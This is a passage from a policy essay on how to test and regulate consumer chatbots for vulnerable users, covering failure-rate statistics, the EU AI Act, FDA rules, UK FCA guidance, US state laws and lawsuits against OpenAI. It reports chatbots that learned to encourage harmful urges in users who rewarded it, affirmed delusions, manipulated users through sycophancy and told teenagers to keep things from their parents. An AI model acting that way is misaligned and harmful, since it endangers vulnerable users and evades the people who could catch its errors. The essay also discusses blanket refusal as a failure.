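Researchers have partial solutions. A person with bipolar disorder can consent between episodes, though the ability the researcher wants to test may have returned by then. People can donate old chatbot transcripts once they have recovered, as long as they understand what they are sharing. Researchers could also plant harmless mistakes, such as a wrong opening time for a museum, and correct them a minute later. This would give a first estimate of how often distressed people doubt a chatbot, but it wouldn't apply to beliefs that come from their illness.

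Participants in the FDA's label comprehension studies don't take the drug, so the FDA sees little reason to exclude anyone. People with dementia could similarly comment on a printed AI reply that nobody will act on, with a supporter beside them.

None of this justifies releasing a product untested. People in crisis will use it anyway, without having agreed to be part of an experiment and with no researcher watching. A developer who can't ethically measure how many errors these users catch should assume they catch none.

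### How many conversations are enough

Suppose that a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations with a particular group. If the conversations are independent, the chance of n in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To show that fewer than one in 1,000 conversations fail, a developer needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. If one fails, the developer needs about 4,700 in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. The developer should fix these totals in advance, because one who keeps adding conversations until the result looks good can eventually pass by chance.

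A product has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true failure rate were one in 2,000, it would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure only 22% of the time. At one in 10,000, it would do so 74% of the time.

All 3,000 conversations have to come from the vulnerable group, because a random sample of 3,000 ChatGPT users would include only about two who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, by OpenAI's estimate. Weilnhammer and colleagues held 18 conversations per chatbot for each vulnerability. Even if a chatbot had handled all 18 perfectly, its failure rate in such conversations could have been as high as 15%.

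The conversations also have to be independent, and 20 conversations with the same simulated patient are not. If there are m conversations per patient and the correlation between their results is r, the number of independent conversations they are worth is:

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

With 150 invented patients, 20 conversations each and a correlation of only 0.1 between conversations with the same patient, the 3,000 conversations provide as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. This raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.29%. Adding invented patients would help more than adding conversations with the same ones.

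Missed failures weaken the result further. If the judge notices only a share d of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(nd), so if the judge misses half of them, the test needs twice as many conversations to reach the same bound.

This is a lot of testing, but feasible. Five groups would need 15,000 conversations, less than a third of what Transluce ran, although Transluce divided its conversations among 77 versions. A limit of one failure in 1,000 conversations isn't especially strict. Someone who has 20 conversations a week would encounter a failure about once a year.

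### A pass rule

The product should pass separately for each group of users, under a rule like this:

upper bound on the error rate × (1 − lower bound on the catch rate) ≤ limit

The error rate covers harmful errors in that group's conversations. The catch rate is assumed to be zero unless someone has measured it in the same group for the same kind of error. The developer sets the limit before testing, and sets it lower for more harmful errors.

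The invented results below apply a limit of 0.1%, with 95% bounds and independent conversations.

| Group | Harmful errors in test | Upper bound on error rate | Catch rate credited | Uncaught errors, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm adults | 3 in 3,000 | 0.26% | 75% (caught 160 of 200) | 0.06% | Pass |
| People in acute distress | 0 in 3,000 | 0.10% | 0% (not measured) | 0.10% | Pass |
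| People with dementia | 3 in 3,000 | 0.26% | 0% (not measured) | 0.26% | Fail |
| People with psychosis | 0 in 300 | 1.0% | 0% (not measured) | 1.0% | Fail |

Calm adults and people with dementia received equally good answers, but only the calm adults had shown that they could catch the errors. Three hundred conversations are too few to show that the product is safe for people with psychosis, though it may well be.

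If the product fails, the developer could keep it open to people with dementia but take dangerous questions away from the model, as with the dose calculator, or arrange for someone else to check the answers and measure how many errors that person catches. The developer should also run the tests on healthy users with ordinary questions, since a chatbot that refused everybody could pass the tests for every group without helping anyone. It needs to repeat the tests after each update that could change the answers, because a model's behaviour can get worse quickly, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

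## Laws that do and do not rely on the user

No law in force in the European Union or the United States seems to require developers of consumer chatbots to apply a pass rule like this one. Some laws require a trained person to oversee an AI system, but mostly where an organisation such as a hospital or employer uses it. Others protect people who can't look after themselves. Anyone harmed in a case these laws don't cover can usually only sue, and the court may then ask how carefully the user should have checked the AI's output.

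### Trained overseers in the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

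A hospital that sorts emergency patients with AI will have to assign a trained overseer, but the Act doesn't require one for a parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's fever needs an ambulance. Article 26 covers only high-risk AI. AI is high-risk if it is used in an area on the Act's list, such as hiring, credit scoring or emergency triage, or if it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. An ordinary chatbot meets neither condition. Article 26 also applies only to "deployers", a term that excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

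The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* says the Act classifies mental health applications as high-risk. That is too broad, because the Act's list of high-risk uses has no such category. A mental health app would usually be high-risk only if it were a medical device that needed an outside assessment.

Even the hospital doesn't have these duties yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules days before many of them were due to apply, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one aim of the delay was to let companies have the necessary technical standards before the rules apply.

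Since August 2026, the Act has required disclosure that a chatbot is AI, unless this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Under the Act's preamble, developers should consider people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but only if the system is also meant for them. Otherwise, the exception depends on what a careful person would notice, so it is least suited to users who are confused or very young.

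### When US law lets software rely on a doctor

American device law explicitly relies on users to catch errors in some medical software. Since 2016, software that helps with medical decisions has been exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, it must work from medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional. The fourth condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations and so doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

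FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software, what data it used and how well it performed. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. These recommendations ask for much more than a notice that the software can make mistakes. But the condition is about what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a developer doesn't have to show that doctors do the review or how many errors they catch.

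FDA doesn't accept this argument for urgent decisions, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. For example, it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted a heart problem within the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it.

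Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls this position controversial, because doctors make urgent decisions all the time and FDA supports its worry about automation bias with a single article from 2004. The law firm has a point about the evidence, but FDA's position is reasonable, because even a well-trained person can't be a safeguard without time to check. This applies even more to a parent with a crying child.

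The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or their caregivers. Under FDA's current guidance, published on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January, such software "meet[s] the definition of a device". In principle, then, US law doesn't accept a parent's oversight as a substitute for a doctor's.

Chatbots can often avoid the rule. The FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for many low-risk products. Whether software counts as a device also depends on its intended use, which regulators judge largely from how the company describes and markets it. Telling users not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice therefore strengthens the developer's case that it isn't a medical device. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that general-purpose and wellness products frequently avoid being classed as devices, even when people use them much like medical care. The parent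 may therefore have less protection when using a general chatbot than when using an app sold to calculate children's doses.

### The European ban on exploiting vulnerability

Some laws protect users without expecting them to check anything. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the AI materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Regulators don't have to prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour. The ban has been in force since February 2025 and covers ordinary chatbots. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

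The model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for doing so. The ban might cover this kind of behaviour. If a real chatbot did this to people with an addiction or a psychiatric disability, the company could hardly defend itself by pointing to good average scores.

But the ban doesn't cover ordinary mistakes. A chatbot that gets the paracetamol dose wrong for everyone isn't exploiting the parent, even if the parent is the person least likely to notice.

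The list of vulnerabilities also leaves some people out. A man with schizophrenia would probably qualify as disabled, but a healthy woman whose husband died last week might not qualify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the ban exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it and it isn't specific to a social or economic situation. A separate ban on manipulative techniques may sometimes protect lonely users, but a regulator would have to show that the chatbot manipulated or deceived them.

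### Contextual vulnerability

De Freitas and Cohen (2025) describe a broader idea, contextual vulnerability, in *Disclosure, Humanizing, and Contextual Vulnerability of Generative AI Chatbots*. Under this idea, the risk comes from the situation in which a person uses a chatbot, so someone outside every recognised vulnerable group can still be vulnerable. A person who downloads a wellness app to sleep better may end up telling its chatbot about their despair, partly because it seems human. The company may never have intended or prepared for this use.

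The idea resembles the clinical rule that a person's capacity is judged for one decision at one time. It would cover people whom a list of disabilities misses, such as the drunk pharmacist and the recently bereaved. It also makes the company partly responsible, because the company decides how human the chatbot seems and what kind of app it appears in.

De Freitas and Cohen use this idea to argue that the law should require companies to disclose when a product uses a generative AI chatbot, even if regulators wouldn't class the product as high-risk. Without this information, a person can't decide what to confide or how far to trust the reply. The argument is strongest for products in which a machine could pass for a human coach or counsellor, and weaker for ChatGPT, whose users mostly know what it is.

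A duty based on contextual vulnerability could go further and require companies to prepare for the situations in which people use their products. British financial regulation already does this.

### How British banks have to treat vulnerable customers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published guidance in 2021 that defines vulnerable customers as people whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. The guidance describes four kinds of circumstance that can make people vulnerable. The right-hand column applies them to chatbot users.

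| FCA category | What it covers | A chatbot user it would include |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Illness or disability that affects everyday tasks | The person with dementia who forgets the warning |
| Life events | Events such as bereavement, job loss or divorce | Someone asking for advice the week after a funeral |
| Resilience | Little ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks | Someone with nobody else to turn to |
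| Capability | Limited knowledge, confidence, literacy or digital skills | A second-language speaker who can't follow a medicine leaflet |

FCA surveys have found that around half of British adults have at least one of these characteristics, so firms can't treat vulnerable customers as exceptions. The FCA expects them to understand what their customers are likely to need, to take this into account when designing products, and to monitor whether vulnerable customers do as well as others. Firms still have to design for customers who don't tell them about their circumstances.

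Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. A bank that puts a chatbot on its website is responsible for how the chatbot treats confused or bereaved customers. Those customers don't have this protection when they ask a general chatbot about their debts.

Financial regulation is a limited model for regulating chatbots. The FCA authorises the firms it supervises and can stop them from doing business, whereas no equivalent regulator licenses chatbots. A bank can also correct a mistaken payment with a refund, which is not possible for harms such as an overdose. A duty to achieve good outcomes is harder to apply to questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to leave a husband.

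### American state laws on chatbots

Several American states now regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, or AI therapy. These are some of the main laws:

| Law | Start date | What it requires | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and AI may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy itself | State fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
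| New York companion law | November 2025 | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, and a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | State fines of up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | A notice if a reasonable person could take the chatbot for a human, a published suicide protocol, and reminders to take a break for users known to be minors | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
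| Washington's HB 2225 | January 2027 | Notices, a self-harm protocol, and a ban on manipulating minors into continued use | State consumer protection law |

Oregon has passed a companion law that also takes effect in January 2027.

The notices and reminders give users information and leave them to act on it. The suicide protocols rely on users much less. When someone mentions wanting to die, the company has to respond, whether or not they doubt what the chatbot has told them. This improves on a disclaimer but covers only one kind of danger. None of the companion laws deals specifically with a wrong dose or requires a company to measure how often its chatbot confirms a delusion.

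From July 2027, California will require companies to file annual reports that include how many times they referred users to crisis services. This number will be hard to interpret without knowing how many crises each company missed. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 users in crisis, and one recognises 900 of them while the other recognises 450. The second will report half as many referrals, which could make its product look safer. Companies could estimate how many crises they missed by having clinicians read a random sample of conversations.

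SB 243 also gives extra protection only to users the company knows are minors, so a company that doesn't try to find out users' ages has fewer duties under that part of the law. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate age, although age checks have the privacy and accuracy problems described earlier.

Illinois instead keeps a licensed professional responsible for treatment, though that person can use AI for administrative and supporting work. However, companies can get around rules on therapy by presenting their products as life advice, coaching or support (*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots*, 2026), even though a distressed person may have the same conversation whichever way the product is presented.

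### Liability when there is no doctor

Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which applies in most American states, a company that makes a prescription drug can meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. The doctrine is based on the assumption that a doctor understands the warning, knows the patient and decides whether the drug is worth the risk. These are good reasons to trust the doctor as an overseer.

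Courts usually let drug manufacturers rely on doctors to warn patients, but they have made exceptions when patients have little or no contact with a doctor. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man was paralysed after taking a polio vaccine at a mass clinic. No doctor had weighed the risk for him individually, so the court held that the manufacturer had to ensure that a warning reached the people taking the vaccine. In 1985, the highest court in Massachusetts required manufacturers of contraceptive pills to warn users directly, partly because women taking the pill might see a doctor only once a year.

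A consumer chatbot is more like the mass clinic than the doctor's office, because the developer has no professional to warn and so warns the user. Whether a warning to the user is enough depends on what the law assumes about people who receive warnings.

The American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote in its 1965 summary of product law that when a company gives a warning, "the seller may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". It rejected that approach in its 1998 version, under which a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product generally has to do so instead of leaving a significant risk and warning about it. Under the later version, small print would be a poor defence for a developer that could easily have blocked triple doses. These summaries aren't binding, though, and state courts don't all follow the newer one.

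A court would also have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by the mother of the Florida boy whose chatbot asked him to "come home", a federal judge let product claims go forward in 2025. The judge distinguished defects in the app from the ideas expressed in its messages. The parties later settled, so no jury decided the claims. The judge's distinction would be hard to apply to a wrong dose, because the defect and the harmful message are almost the same thing.

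European law will soon be clearer because the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. According to its preamble, warnings alone can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider the specific needs of a product's intended users. Developers may still argue that a wrong answer is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product.

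Even where a developer is liable, a court may reduce the compensation because the user was careless. This affects how much safety the developer has a financial reason to provide. Suppose that a precaution costs B and prevents harm worth H. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the precaution would save it money whenever B is less than H. If courts assign users a share f of the blame for not checking, the precaution saves the developer money only when:

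B < (1 − f)H

For example, a dose checker might cost $4 million and prevent $10 million of harm. If courts assigned 70% of the blame to parents, preventing the harm would save the developer only $3 million, so leaving the checker out would be cheaper. The calculation ignores bad publicity and fines, but it shows why terms that say "you must evaluate" an answer could affect safety even if no user reads them, because the developer has less reason to fix the product if courts give those terms weight.

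Judges could avoid this by asking what the particular user could realistically have noticed. Traditional American negligence law does this for children, comparing them with others of the same age and experience, but it generally holds a drunk adult to the standard of a sober one. That rule may be fair to a pedestrian hit by a drunk driver, but it is a poor way to decide how safe a chatbot should be, because a developer can predict that some users will be drunk.

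The editorial *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings* argues that a licensed clinician who gave some of the advice chatbots have given would probably face a malpractice claim. It also argues that AI companies have made the public responsible for using their products safely, when the companies should have to show the products are safe before releasing them widely.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

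On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of products that were harmful, with an emphasis on children and what OpenAI told their parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable".

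According to the complaints, ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and promoted, assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that, according to Arizona, ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents, friends or the authorities what they have told it. If this is true, the people most likely to notice ChatGPT's mistakes would be less likely to hear about them. The states still have to prove these claims.

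OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It said that no system can be perfect, that it would keep working with experts on further safeguards, and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It also told Levy that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. These figures don't show what happens to teenagers who use it for hours while in distress.

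The claim about reliability matters most for user oversight. OpenAI can point out that it tells users to check important information. The states can answer that a company shouldn't promote a product as trustworthy and then blame people for trusting it. Under federal guidance on deceptive marketing, regulators judge a claim aimed at a particular group, such as children or very ill people, by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. State laws differ, but a court that followed this approach would have to consider whether a 13-year-old, as well as a careful adult, would understand the disclaimer.

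Florida sued OpenAI in June, treating ChatGPT as a defective product (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). New York and California are leading an investigation that covers older people and other vulnerable users as well as children (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). Texas sued on 23 October (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). It wants the court to bar minors from ChatGPT and make OpenAI get approval for new models from a court-appointed expert.

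The eight states also want changes to how ChatGPT works, along with civil penalties and damages, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Changes to the product could protect people who would never notice an error. A settlement that only added more prominent warnings would leave these people no better protected than they are now.

### Weighing the policy choices

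Disclosure is the cheapest option and interferes least with adults' choices. It is worth requiring where people might mistake a chatbot for a person or a medical service. But it shouldn't reduce a company's other duties, because most of the work of catching errors comes after the user has read the notice.

Age limits protect some children from harms they can't be expected to recognise. But a complete ban like the one Texas wants would also take ChatGPT away from teenagers who use it for homework, or who have no adult they can safely ask about sex or abuse. Enforcing the ban could require adults to prove their age too, and it would not have helped Allan Brooks, who was 47. Safer defaults for teenagers seem better than a ban, if tests show that the defaults work.

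A duty of care, like the one British banks have, covers people of any age and doesn't require a diagnosis. But it is vague, and a developer unsure what counts as reasonable care may refuse every medical question to be safe. People with the least access to a doctor would lose the most. Courts and regulators could reduce this risk by treating harmful refusals as failures too. They should also judge a company by whether it prepared for foreseeable users, since even a careful company will sometimes make mistakes. Disability advocates would have good reason to object if companies met the duty by shutting out disabled people, and the UN disability convention would support their objection.

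Testing before release would make the duty more definite, but people disagree about how much to require. In the American Academy's collection of expert views, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman wants the FDA and professional bodies to evaluate AI mental health treatments as they would any other health care. Nicholas Jacobson, who worked on the therapy chatbot Therabot, wants randomised trials for tools intended for clinical use. Daniel Barron thinks regulators should look at the specific task, since an AI that schedules appointments may not need formal regulation.

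Alison Darcy, whose company made the therapy chatbot Woebot, gives the best account of what safety work costs. Woebot's safety system included a committee chaired by an outside doctor, a doctoral-level head of monitoring, and staff to investigate and document each incident. More than 1.5 million people used Woebot, and the company detected no serious adverse events. Darcy still warns that when safety work is extremely expensive and slow, companies may be tempted to operate as if they weren't regulated. Woebot has since closed, while general chatbots with far less clinical supervision have many more users. A strict rule that applied only to products marketed as therapy could push more distressed people towards products whose makers avoid the word.

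Barron's approach seems the most practical if regulators apply it to how people use a product as well as to its stated purpose. A general chatbot wouldn't need a clinical trial to write birthday poems. But if many people ask it about medicine doses or suicide, its developer should have to test those conversations with simulated vulnerable users and publish the failure rate for each group. Testing five groups would take roughly 15,000 conversations, a minor expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

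The expense would be greater for a small company, but it could rely on the test results for the model it buys and test only its own changes. A regulator could also provide a shared set of simulated patients. It would have to keep some secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass the test without making them safer for real people.
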